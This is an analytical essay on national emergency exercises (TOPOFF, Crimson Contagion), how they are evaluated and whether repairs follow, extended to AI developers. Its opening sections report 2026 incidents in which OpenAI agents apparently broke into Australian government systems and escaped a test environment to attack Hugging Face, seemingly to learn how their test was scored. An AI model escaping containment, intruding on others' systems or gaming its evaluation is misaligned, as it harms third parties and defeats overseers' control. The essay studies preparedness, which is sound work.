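OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the victim. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI's explanation for the delay in telling the victim, "validating and investigating the facts". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned that it is better to inform people even when the information is incomplete.

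The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tip-offs, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister admitted staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. After seeing the e-mail, staff waited over a weekend before starting to verify it. The agency rated the impact as low and concentrated on repairs. The government's AI specialists were among the last to know, because the agency did not contact the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it on 19 September.

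The first report was also wrong, or at least incomplete. OpenAI's e-mail, sent after a month's wait to validate the facts, said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. A briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

A morning's tabletop exercise could have exposed several of these problems cheaply. Somebody would have asked whom OpenAI should call in Canberra, and which officials need to know when an intruder is an AI agent. A discussion would not have shown that OpenAI could overlook an intrusion for eight weeks. To test that, organisers could plant a harmless trace in a company's test records, with its management's consent, and time how long the staff take to find it.

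The case also makes the invented events list for a poisoning look optimistic, because the AI company in the list e-mails the FBI on the first day. The two situations differ, since that company is watching a customer, while OpenAI had to look back through its own tests. But planners could reasonably write a second version in which the company's message arrives weeks late, goes to a general mailbox and contains a mistake.

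### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, was attacked more aggressively the following month. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to ITPro, the agents had broken out of a closed test environment. Hugging Face therefore announced the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, whereas in Australia the developer had to tell the victim.

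METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test would be scored. An ordinary investigator, looking for a thief or a foreign government, would have had little chance of working out that motive from the victim's computers alone. The developer had the agents' messages and could also shut the agents down.

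Planners who had started work 22 months earlier, in September 2024, would probably have rejected such a script as implausible.

Both incidents were accidents during tests, and neither crossed from computers into biology or chemistry, so they are poor evidence that an AI-enabled poisoning is likely. They are much better evidence that responders may depend on a developer for basic facts, such as whether an AI agent was involved, what it was trying to do and whether it has stopped.

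A controller playing the developer by telephone would probably know too much, because the controller has the script, while OpenAI's real staff needed weeks to piece together what had happened. If the developer's own staff took part, organisers could see how long they take to find the right records, who must approve the records' release, and whether lawyers delay the first call.

### The White House accord

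The two incidents helped make AI safety a subject for presidents and prime ministers, but American developers still appear to have no duty to take part in exercises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The heads of Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

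Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from entering other people's systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator both check that these controls work, and a board committee oversees the process. Published accounts of the terms mention no exercises with government and no deadline for telling victims about a breach. The commitments cover preventing incidents and fixing the company's controls, whereas a national exercise would test what the company does for everyone else after an incident.

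The accord's looser provisions could still lead to exercises. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could include joint exercises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method, so an outside evaluator could also ask a company to rehearse its response to an escaped agent. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* adds that the measures could later become law. Each of these possibilities depends on the companies or Congress choosing to do more than the accord calls for.

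The Congressional Research Service names no AI developer among the participants in the current national exercise, although its subject, cyber-attacks on infrastructure, would have made it a natural place to start including them. The list gives only examples of the private partners, so a developer may still be involved. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has held smaller tabletop exercises with AI companies since 2024.

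A legal duty to report breaches might do more than the accord to bring developers into exercises. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support such a duty. It would set a deadline and name an office to contact, and a company and the government could practise meeting that deadline together, although the company would not have to join an exercise.

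## How performance is observed and judged

Outsiders can follow OpenAI's slow warning to Australia day by day because a minister gave parliament the e-mails. Exercise organisers need a similar record of who knew what and when, and evaluators have to collect much of it while the players are still working.

### Observation, reconstruction and analysis

HSEEP divides evaluation into three steps, which the DHS Office of Inspector General described in its review of TOPOFF 3. Evaluators collect data (observation), work out what happened and when (reconstruction), and work out why (analysis).

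FEMA's Central City example shows why the order matters. Staff there must alert the public within 15 minutes of hearing about a spill. Before the exercise, planners would turn this objective into an Exercise Evaluation Guide, a form listing the tasks an evaluator should watch for and the target players should reach. Afterwards, analysts might put together a timeline like this invented one.

| Time | Event | Source |
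|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A lorry driver reports the spill | Telephone log |
| 10:04 | The duty officer drafts an alert and rings the manager who must approve it | Evaluator in the operations room |
| 10:17 | The manager comes out of a meeting and approves the alert | Evaluator outside the manager's office |
| 10:21 | The alert goes out | Log of the alert system |

The staff took 19 minutes and missed the target. An evaluator who saw only the operations room would have watched a duty officer make no progress for 13 minutes, and might have recommended more training for her. The full timeline shows that she was waiting for approval. Analysts would then ask why only one person could approve an alert, and might find that the plan doesn't name a deputy, which would be easy to fix.

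Analysts can also work up from tasks to activities and capabilities. In Central City, drafting the alert is a task, warning residents is an activity, and public information is the capability it serves. Staff can carry out each task correctly and still fail at the activity if the tasks together take too long.

The *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercise Evaluation Toolkit*, from Harvard's HSPH-LAMPS programme on measuring preparedness, advises planners to start on the evaluation as soon as they have set their objectives. If an objective contains no time or quantity, the evaluator has nothing to measure performance against.

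When play ends, the players hold a hotwash, an immediate debriefing while their memories are fresh. The controllers and evaluators then hold their own debriefing, where, according to a FEMA training course, they discuss strengths, areas for improvement and progress towards the objectives. When CNA, a non-profit research organisation, studies emergencies, it holds interviews and hotwashes before reconstructing events, according to its *Real World Incident Analysis*, which lets analysts check what people remember against the logs. Players usually know only what happened in their own room, and some may not want to criticise a manager sitting beside them.

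Time differences between sites make it harder to reconstruct an exercise. TOPOFF 4 took place partly in Guam, which was 17 hours ahead of Portland, so a message sent from Guam at 09:00 on Tuesday reached Oregon at 16:00 on Monday. Analysts have to convert every log entry to the same time zone before they can tell which of two decisions came first.

The evaluation of TOPOFF 3 ran from 3 March to 30 September 2005 and covered a month of intelligence play and five days of full-scale play. It focused on high-level coordination, plans and procedures. The organisers encouraged each agency to evaluate itself against its own objectives, so a weakness inside one hospital would probably have gone unrecorded unless the hospital itself looked for it.

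### The rating scale

After-action reports centre on core capabilities, FEMA's term for the broad abilities a community needs in an emergency. Evaluators give each capability one of four ratings. Implexa's *emergency after action report*, instructions for drafting these reports, lists the ratings as performed without challenges, performed with some challenges, performed with major challenges, and unable to be performed.

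Under HSEEP's definitions, only "unable to be performed" means that the players missed the objective. "Major challenges" means that they achieved it but put people at risk, interfered with other work or departed from their plans. Evaluators who applied these definitions strictly would give Central City's 19-minute alert the same rating as no alert at all. Many would probably choose "major challenges" instead, so the same performance could receive two different ratings.

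The handling of the national medicine stockpile in TOPOFF 2, which long predates this scale, would be just as hard to rate. The organisers concluded that staff had successfully requested, received, divided and handed out the antibiotics. But there was confusion over how to request them, and local governments gave the public inconsistent advice about who should seek them and where the plague had been released. One evaluator might rate this "some challenges". Another might choose "major" because people who were given the wrong release site could have missed treatment. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell which problem the evaluator had in mind.

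Vague objectives cause a different problem. The inspectors wrote that TOPOFF 3's four objectives were "addressed and met", but also that the exercise had exposed a fundamental lack of understanding of the new national plan at every level of government. Both can be true because the objective on incident management was to test procedures, which an exercise can do even if the players fail. Officials who want to know whether the country was ready would learn more from the criticism than from the finding that the objectives were met.

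### What evaluators found in TOPOFF 2

After the simulated explosion in Seattle in 2003, federal, state and local teams measured radiation and sent their readings to one or more places for analysis. According to the *TOPOFF 2 After Action Summary Report*, poor coordination of this work made it harder to give top officials timely, consistent and valid information.

Officials also had plume models, which are computer forecasts of where the material from an explosion will travel. Many responders and decision-makers did not understand that these forecasts are most useful in the first hours and matter less once teams have taken readings. For example, a model might show radioactive dust drifting north-east when readings later show that most of it fell to the east. An official who treats the forecast as a map of the contamination might then evacuate the wrong streets, and one who receives both maps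 without an explanation might conclude that the scientists disagree.

The organisers wanted agencies to learn from the trouble how important it is to coordinate their measurements through the Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center, which gathers and assesses radiation data. The National Response Team put more weight on distance. Three counties, a city, the state, the FBI and FEMA had each opened an emergency operations centre, so the staff who assessed the data were separated from the people who had to act on it and could not easily discuss with them what the readings meant. The team also found that no centre in Seattle kept an adequate, up-to-date picture of the incident. It recommended one centre each at local, regional and national level, with the technical staff sitting beside the decision-makers.

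These explanations call for different fixes, and TOPOFF 2 alone can't show which is better, because nobody ran the same attack with fewer centres. The National Response Team's view has some outside support, as Colorado's health officials also wanted to work in a single room in 2000. But better training would probably have helped regardless of the number of rooms, since an official can misread a forecast even when its author is in the same room.

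Another finding depended on comparing records from the site with records from the hospital side. The staff coordinating the hospitals knew that teams had detected radiation at the site, but the evaluators found no sign in their data that commanders had told these staff why rescuers had to weigh the risks before going in. The hospital side also did not always know when commanders had stopped the rescue because of further explosive devices, some suspected and some real. An observer at only one location would have seen commanders sensibly protecting their crews or doctors waiting for patients, but not the gap in communication between them. Reconstructing events from both sets of records can reveal that gap, although a missing record is weaker evidence than a recorded mistake, because someone could have given the explanation by phone without an evaluator hearing it.

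In Illinois, much of what hospitals discussed by telephone and slow fax was the number of free beds, specialised rooms and pieces of equipment. Faxing made some forms harder to read, and staff could make a mistake each time they copied the figures by hand. State officials could therefore have had an accurate bed count that was hours old, or a recent one with mistakes.

The hospitals also ran short of staff and isolation rooms. They turned conference rooms and lobbies into isolation wards, and used a tent and surgery, radiology and endoscopy rooms as negative-pressure rooms, where lower air pressure keeps germs from drifting out. Evaluators could record that staff found this extra space, but not how long it would have been enough, because the exercise ended when much less than half of the infected people had reached the medical system.

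If the true share of patients already in care was 40%, three more would still have been on their way for every two in care. A shortage at that point is good evidence of a shortage later, since the new patients would only add to it. But a hospital that was coping then might have failed two days later.

### Evaluating TOPOFF 4

The organisers of TOPOFF 2 wanted it to be a baseline for rigorous comparison with later exercises, and said that a detailed reconstruction made its findings traceable. Readers can't trace much from the public summary, which has 14 pages, four of them listing participants. The full report has 437 pages and is available on The Black Vault.

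TOPOFF 4 offered the best chance of a comparison because its scenario again involved terrorists setting off dirty bombs, this time in Portland, Phoenix and Guam. More than 650 evaluators watched the exercise in October 2007, some of them trained only the day before. An exercise this large needs that many evaluators because important decisions are made in many rooms at once. But an evaluator who has only just learned what a radiation team does may not notice when the team skips a step. Two evaluators may also time the same request differently, one from when an office sent it and the other from when the next office received it.

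The first official account, the Department of Homeland Security's *Top Officials 4 (TOPOFF 4) After Action Quick Look Report* (2007), came out a month later, before the reconstruction was finished. Many of its entries are things that participants reported. For example, some complained of delays in receiving "tear-line" reports, versions of secret intelligence reports that leave out the most sensitive material so that more people can read them. The evaluators planned to check these complaints against data from the controllers who ran the intelligence play. Until then, the length of the delays was unknown.

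The same account lists a federal modelling centre's work as a strength because the centre produced its forecasts in line with procedures revised in December 2006. It also reports that decision-makers had difficulty interpreting plume forecasts and using them to decide what to do and what to tell the public. Evaluators using a guide that covered only whether the centre had followed its procedures would have recorded a success, even though the forecasts exist to help people make decisions.

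Accounts of the federal centre for radiation data also differed. The Department of Homeland Security found that the centre had difficulty coordinating with state officials in Oregon. But ORISE's *Business Areas*, a page by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which had helped to develop the centre's new paperless data system, describes data passing "seamlessly" to responders in Portland. It also says public health officials considered the system a huge success. The readings may well have arrived promptly while the centre and state officials still disagreed about who should do what. Neither account is strong evidence of how well the centre served Oregon, because the department's finding was preliminary and ORISE was describing its own product.

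The evidence of trouble with plume forecasts is stronger because the trouble appeared in both exercises, four years apart and in different states. A problem seen only in Seattle might have come from one badly written briefing or one confused official.

### Research on evaluation methods

Researchers usually judge a measurement by its reliability and its validity. A reliable measurement gives similar results when repeated in similar conditions, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. For an exercise, the main question of validity is whether people who do well in it would also do well in a real emergency.

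Even for individual health workers, most assessments of disaster management have limited evidence of validity and reliability, according to *Instruments for the assessment of disaster management among healthcare professionals*, a review of the questionnaires and tests that researchers use. Developers typically asked experts and future users whether the questions made sense and covered the subject. Many also checked internal consistency, which is whether a person's answers to related questions agree. Few compared the scores with any other measure. A nurse who is overconfident about everything will give very consistent answers, so internal consistency alone can't show that she would cope with a disaster.

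Many studies of exercises rely on participants' opinions. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* lists questionnaires and rating scales as the most common evaluation method, citing nine studies that used them and three that gave an exam afterwards.

In the full-scale exercise of a series on infectious mass-casualty incidents in ports, 17 people rated their own abilities before and after. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* reports that the ratings rose in five of the six areas, by 18% to 63%, and calls the improvement robust. The ratings are strong evidence that the participants felt more capable. They may also have become more capable, since people learn from practice, but someone who has just spent a day working hard at a task is likely to feel better at it whether or not they have improved.

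The researchers also noted that the lowest rating before an exercise rose from 1 in the first command exercise to 2 in the later full-scale one, and took this as a sign that repeated practice was working. However, the lowest rating can depend on a single person, so it could also have risen because the least confident participant missed the later exercise.

Some studies collect better evidence. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, includes a 2019 study by So of a virtual tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the exercise, and again one and six months later, and independent evaluators filled in observation forms. The later surveys can show whether the benefit fades, and the observers provide a check on participants' self-assessments. But ten of the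 review's 15 articles describe a single exercise, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from how a particular team performed that day.

Combining after-action reports from many exercises could help with this, provided that the reports are good enough. If one report gives the time of every decision and another mentions only that "communication was a challenge", readers can't use the two to work out how often communication fails. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, commissioned two papers that combined findings from such reports on public health emergencies. Because the committee was concerned about the reports' rigour, detail and validity, it also commissioned a separate assessment of their quality, which used an 11-item checklist.

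A poorly designed exercise can also produce a bad result. In *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises*, Sheikhbardsiri, Nekoei-Moghadam and colleagues (2022) set out to measure the quality of exercise design in the health sector, starting from interviews with 25 professionals and a review of earlier work. Such a score could help evaluators decide whether the players or the planners were responsible for a bad result. It would have been useful after TOPOFF 3, when some participants blamed the scenario.

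### What a single run can show

Even a well-designed exercise with experienced evaluators normally happens once. Suppose a state has to get antibiotics to its clinics within 48 hours and succeeds. Its true success rate is the proportion of times it would succeed in many repeats of the exercise under similar conditions. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

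When every attempt succeeds, the upper end of the interval is 100%, and the lower end is the true success rate at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time. With one success in one attempt, the chance of the result equals the true rate, so the lower end is 2.5%. With ten successes in ten attempts, the chance is the true rate raised to the tenth power, which is 2.5% when the rate is about 69%.

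| Result | True success rates that fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 successes in 3 runs | 29% to 100% |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | 69% to 100% |
| 35 successes in 35 runs | 90% to 100% |

One successful exercise is weak evidence of reliable performance. At one national exercise every two years, 35 runs would take about 70 years, and the antibiotics, officials and plans would change many times in that period. People who test AI systems have a big advantage because they can often give a model the same task 35 times in a day.

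Evaluators could compare the 64 hospitals in Illinois to learn how much hospitals differ. But all of them faced the same outbreak in the same week and depended on the same state officials, so TOPOFF 2 counts as one run, not 64, for estimating how often the whole state would cope.

The interval also accounts only for chance. If the players know the scenario beforehand, as they did in TOPOFF 2, even 35 successes would show only how well people perform when they expect the attack and have prepared for it.

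Organisers can fairly reply that they run exercises to find faults, not to estimate a success rate, and a fault needs to appear only once. When calls overwhelmed a telephone system in Illinois, nobody needed to repeat the exercise 35 times to know that this could happen. This reply is particularly strong for shortages, because a real epidemic would put more load on the telephones than the exercise did.

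An exercise is less informative when nothing goes wrong. If a fault appears in half of all runs, one exercise has a 50% chance of revealing it and two have a 75% chance. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, one exercise has only a 10% chance of revealing it, and even ten exercises would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An exercise is therefore good at finding common faults but will usually miss rare ones.

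Evaluators also have to decide whether a fault comes from the response system or from the exercise itself. In TOPOFF 3, a mobile hospital reached New Jersey too early, and evaluators can't tell from that one case whether the cause was a real weakness in how federal agencies send help or the planners' wish to have everyone take part in the same week.

Observing a fault once also doesn't show how often it occurs, which officials need to know when they can't afford to repair everything. How much this matters depends on the cost of the repair. Central City could add a deputy to its plan after one slow alert, because the change is cheap and would do no harm if the delay was a fluke. A state considering replacing its hospitals' communication system would want more evidence, and it could get some without another national exercise. It could ask a few hospitals to send in their bed counts on ten ordinary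 mornings and time how long they take to arrive. This test wouldn't reproduce the load of an epidemic, but it would show whether the reports are slow even without one.

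## Whether the findings lead to repairs

Central City can add a deputy to its plan in an afternoon because the people who found the fault also control the plan. Many of the faults that the TOPOFF exercises exposed were in federal law, White House policy or arrangements between departments, which the organisers could not change themselves. Three of these faults recurred across exercises, and each had a different outcome.

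### Colour codes, disaster law and a single team

The Homeland Security Advisory System ranked the danger of terrorism in five colours, from green for low to red for severe, and its designers meant the levels to guide protective measures. After TOPOFF 2, the organisers reported that participants were unsure what particular agencies should do at red, and that many agencies didn't know what the others would do. A hospital manager who heard that the level had risen from orange to red would know that the danger had increased, but not whether to cancel operations or call in extra staff.

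Two years later, the organisers of TOPOFF 3 concluded that participants still did not understand the levels or use them systematically. In 2007, the organisers of TOPOFF 4 again found the purpose, definitions and consequences of the levels unclear. Managers of the national exercise programme told the DHS Office of Inspector General that they lacked the authority to make the policy decisions needed to fix the problem. The Homeland Security Council marked it for immediate attention after TOPOFF 4, but as of early 2009 nobody had decided whether the Council or the exercise programme would track it.

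The Secretary of Homeland Security, Janet Napolitano, abolished the colour-coded alert levels in 2011. By then the level had stayed at orange for aviation and yellow for everyone else for nearly five years. According to The Washington Times (2011), she told reporters that the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics". The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) describes its replacement, in which each alert summarises the threat, lists what people can do about it and has an end date. As described, the new system answers the complaint of 2003.

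The US dropped its color-coded terror warnings almost eight years after TOPOFF 2. *Color-coded terror warnings to be gone by April 27* (Sullivan, 2011) reports that officials had reviewed the system for more than a year, but the switch took about three months once Napolitano had decided. The announcement doesn't mention the exercises, and officials might have dropped the system without them because comedians mocked it.

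The second fault concerned the Stafford Act, under which Illinois had received less help for a plague in TOPOFF 2 than Washington State had for a dirty bomb. By TOPOFF 3, Congress had not amended the Act, and FEMA still held that biological disasters did not qualify as major disasters. Participants were still confused about which federal help came with an emergency declaration and which with a public health emergency. A major disaster declaration releases more resources and lets agencies recover their costs, whereas in TOPOFF 2 the Department of Health and Human Services had to pay for its own response.

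*Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster Under the Stafford Act?* (Liu, 2009) analysed that question for Congress in December 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, when it was still open. President Trump settled it in practice in 2020. He declared a nationwide emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March and within a month had approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states. But the Act's list of major disasters still does not include infectious disease, so a later president could read it as excluding disease outbreaks, as FEMA did in 2003.

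The third fault was a shortage of people. The Domestic Emergency Support Team brings together specialists from several departments to help the FBI at the site of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. In both 2003 and 2005, the exercise needed the team in two places, and the DHS Office of Inspector General noted that only one deployable team existed. FEMA's *Domestic Emergency Support Team* (2020) describes specialists who can take samples and collect evidence in contaminated places, under a programme that FEMA manages between emergencies. The public record doesn't show whether the government has trained enough of them to send out two teams at once.

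A cabinet secretary removed one of the three faults, a president worked around another in a crisis, and the third may still be there. The exercise programme did not have the power to repair any of them.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, less than five months after TOPOFF 3 ended on 8 April. In a 2009 review, the DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that problems identified during and before TOPOFF 3 had recurred in the response to Katrina and again in TOPOFF 4. It blamed the lack of any process for identifying and carrying out repairs.

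The hurricane arrived less than five months after TOPOFF 3, which left little time to repair anything the exercise had revealed. The evaluation ran until 30 September, so the analysts were still working when the storm hit. The organisers can't use that excuse for the older problems, which had been known since at least 2003. At a conference in early June 2005, twelve weeks before the storm, participants had complained that the exercise was repeating issues identified for resolution in earlier ones.

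The inspectors do not list the problems that recurred in Katrina, so their conclusion is hard to check. Communication failures in an exercise and a hurricane can have the same name but different causes. The recurrence shows that identifying a problem was not enough to prevent it, but it is weaker evidence that a tracking process would have prevented it.

After reviewing TOPOFF 3, inspectors recommended that FEMA work with other departments on procedures defining who does what under the new national plan. FEMA replied that it could not comment because it was busy with Hurricane Katrina.

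### How the corrective-action system worked

Until 2007, the government's exercise method covered how evaluators should work out why something had gone wrong, but not what should happen next. The TOPOFF 3 report therefore told agencies about their problems and encouraged them to improve. An agency could repair its own faults, and several drew up internal plans to do so. Faults shared by several agencies stayed unresolved because no department had the authority to direct another.

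Faults shared by several agencies are harder to repair because every agency has to finish its part. Suppose that requests for antibiotics will stay slow until the health department changes a form, FEMA changes the office that receives it and the state retrains its staff. If each has an 80% chance of finishing within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all three finish is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With five agencies, the chance falls to about 33%. In practice, each agency may also wait to see whether the others act first.

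The Corrective Action Program, which FEMA began in 2007, was supposed to ensure that exercise findings led to repairs. After an exercise produced a list of repairs, committees of officials from several departments would rank them, and the Homeland Security Council would approve them and assign each to a department. FEMA would enter the repairs in a database, where a named contact in each department would record progress.

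The table follows TOPOFF 4, the first exercise to go through this process.

| Date | Step | Months since the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Agencies carry out the exercise | 0 |
| March 2008 | The organisers send the after-action report to an interagency committee | 5 |
| June 2008 | The steering committee ranks the repairs; the report goes to FEMA for a security review | 8 |
| September 2008 | The interagency committee reviews the repairs and passes them to the Council for approval | 11 |
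| November 2008 | FEMA sends the report to department headquarters for release | 13 |
| March 2009 | The database contains no progress updates, and headquarters has not approved the report for release | 17 |

The exercise method required an after-action report within 60 days. A programme official thought 180 days was more realistic, including approval by FEMA and the department. After 17 months, departments had their assignments, but nobody outside them could tell whether they had started work.

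A year and a half later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010) counted 54 corrective actions, ten of which planners had built into National Level Exercise 2009. FEMA explained that the 2009 exercise was about keeping terrorists out of the country, while most of the 54 actions concerned radiation, response or recovery. It also thought varying the threat was more useful than testing the same abilities every year. In its comments on the draft report, FEMA asked the inspectors to change a heading that said the actions had not been "incorporated" to one that said they were not "relevant", and the inspectors made the change.

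FEMA's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Planners don't need a national exercise to test each repair, and other departments ran smaller exercises. The Department of Energy's Empire 09 simulated a dirty bomb and let agencies practise working with the federal centre for radiation data, which had caused trouble in both TOPOFF 2 and TOPOFF 4. The Environmental Protection Agency's Liberty RadEx in 2010 dealt with long-term recovery from a similar attack.

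The wording of the repairs was a bigger weakness. Of the ten actions carried into 2009, five were only to consider, evaluate or investigate something, such as web conferencing. An agency can complete an action like that by holding one meeting, even if nobody uses the tool afterwards. Other actions, such as aligning the schedules of meetings and reports, had results that an inspector could check.

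The inspectors also found that some departments had never named a contact for the repairs. Departments often did not replace contacts who left. FEMA managers said people had put more effort into running exercises than into correcting the problems the exercises revealed. FEMA could enter a repair in the database but had no power to make another department carry it out. The inspectors found no law or presidential order that explicitly required departments to comply.

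The inspectors recommended regulations requiring departments to name contacts and report progress. FEMA objected to using regulations and suggested a White House directive instead, which the inspectors accepted. FEMA was probably right, because it is part of a single department and a president is better placed to give orders to the Secretary of Defense. But a president can ignore or replace a directive more easily than a law.

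FEMA's lack of authority over other departments is only part of the problem. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) found that FEMA had not given its own staff clear guidance on how to track or prioritize the corrective actions assigned to FEMA, over which it had full authority. GAO found in December 2014 that departments taking part in national exercises monitored their own corrective actions but did not report their status, so outsiders could not tell whether the repairs had been made.

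### GAO's findings in 2020

GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) reports that by January 2020, FEMA had completed reviews of 29% of the disasters since the start of 2017. Another 43% were pending or in progress, and for the remaining 27% FEMA had either not done a review or did not know its status. These figures cover real disasters, so they show how FEMA handled lessons in general, not those from a particular exercise.

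FEMA tracked lessons from the disasters in Excel files. It had adopted a Defense Department database after an earlier GAO recommendation but abandoned it by July 2019, partly because staff found it hard to use. When a regional office passed a problem to headquarters, it generally could not see what happened next. Each region had one or two people to write the reviews, and they were often needed for the next disaster. State governments, by contrast, had to report within 90 days on exercises they ran with certain federal grants.

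GAO made four recommendations and has since closed them all as implemented. In January 2022, FEMA issued guidance on which reviews to do first, how long they should take and when to share them. In June 2022, it launched an Issue Resolution System to record problems and track the work on them. When GAO closed the tracking recommendation, it wrote that the system should work "if fully utilized by FEMA personnel". FEMA had already tried two databases. The one it set up in 2007 still had no progress updates two years later, and FEMA stopped using the other, which was the Defense Department's. A better test of the new system would be the share of repairs in it that are finished on time.

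The system is FEMA's official record for major declared disasters, which don't include national exercises. The Congressional Research Service suggested in July 2026 that Congress consider tracking the repairs from the current exercise and providing money specifically for them, so there is probably no established process that does both.

Money has gone elsewhere even when a gap was well known. States and cities have rated cybersecurity among their weakest abilities since 2013. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2018, they spent $7.3 billion of $8.3 billion in federal preparedness grants on other areas, such as response and prevention, which they already considered stronger. FEMA encouraged them to spend more on the weak areas but did not require it. A required cyber programme might have left some emergency offices with nobody to run them, because the grants help pay for their only full-time employee.

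### Secrecy

The government marked every TOPOFF after-action report "For Official Use Only" and lent copies to a limited number of agencies, though it published a summary of TOPOFF 2. For TOPOFF 4, FEMA held a one-day conference in Oklahoma City to tell the rest of the country what the exercise had revealed, with a half-hour presentation and a restricted handout. It invited officials from 56 states and territories, and 142 people from 26 of them took part, two-thirds online. The inspectors date the conference to March 2007, but that is seven months before the exercise, so they presumably meant 2008. The results of recent national exercises are not public either, apart from an executive summary for 2022.

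Some secrecy is justified because a list of hospitals that can't isolate patients, or of networks that nobody monitors at night, would help an attacker until somebody repairs the faults. But secrecy also stops people outside the exercise from learning from it or asking why a repair is late, so departments have less reason to hurry.

Officials could publish the progress of repairs without describing the faults. For example, FEMA could report that the Department of Energy has finished four of its nine repairs from the 2026 exercise and is late with two. Members of Congress would then know which department to question, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. The system FEMA set up in 2007 required about the same information, but only officials could see it.

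### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

The Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises on pandemic influenza, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought a new strain of influenza to the United States, and the first US case appeared in Chicago. The planners' model projected 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part in the main functional exercise in August.

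The department's staff wrote a draft after-action report that October, which The New York Times published in March 2020. They found that federal agencies were unsure who led the response, that the department lacked the funds and clear legal powers to lead it, and that states did not know how to ask for supplies. Factories could not make enough masks, needles and syringes. Doubt about who was in charge had also arisen 16 years earlier in TOPOFF 2, over help for Illinois.

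Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, less than five months after the August exercise. Health and Human Services led the federal response until the White House put FEMA in charge in the third week of March 2020. Hospitals ran short of masks, and states competed with one another and with the federal government to buy them. Congress then provided about $16 billion for the national stockpile of medical supplies in a law signed on 27 March.

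FEMA had separately foreseen much the same problems. A pandemic scenario it published in 2019, which GAO reproduced, included months without a vaccine and shortages of medical supplies, beds and health workers. GAO told Congress in 2020 that the National Biodefense Strategy, a federal plan for biological threats, was still in the early stages of implementation when the pandemic began.

Nobody could have built mask factories between August and January, so it would be unfair to blame the department for not fixing that problem in time. But officials could have decided which department leads and told states which office to call within a few weeks, if someone with authority over both departments had set a deadline. The exercise's warning about masks also came late, since the government had drawn heavily on its stock during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced it. Congress did not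 provide the money until people were dying.

Officials who worked through the Crimson Contagion scenario in August may have reacted faster in January because of it, though there is no way to test this. But an exercise can teach its players a great deal without anyone fixing the faults it reveals.

### Who could order a repair at an AI company

Suppose that a future national exercise includes an AI developer, and that evaluators find its staff would take eight weeks to notice that an agent had broken into somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2026. The history of the earlier exercises suggests an argument about what would happen next:

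1. People reliably repair a fault only if someone has the authority to order the repair, the money to pay for it and a deadline for finishing it.
2. For a fault inside an AI company, the company has the authority and the money, but outsiders mostly can't order a repair or set a deadline.
3. Such a fault will therefore be repaired reliably only if the company binds itself to repair it.

The first premise fits the three recurring faults and the shortage of masks. It needs the word "reliably" because people sometimes repair things without a deadline, as the agencies that made their own plans after TOPOFF 3 did. FEMA neglected its own corrective actions, which shows that authority alone isn't enough.

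Federal departments could not give one another orders, but a company's chief executive can order engineers to search the test records every night and pay for the work the same day. A company may well repair such a fault faster than a government could. Repairs are harder to secure when they would delay a product or when the company doesn't accept the finding.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders some leverage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A slow response in an exercise harms nobody, so a developer would not have to report it. The Medicare intrusion probably would not have counted either, unless investigators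 found that the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

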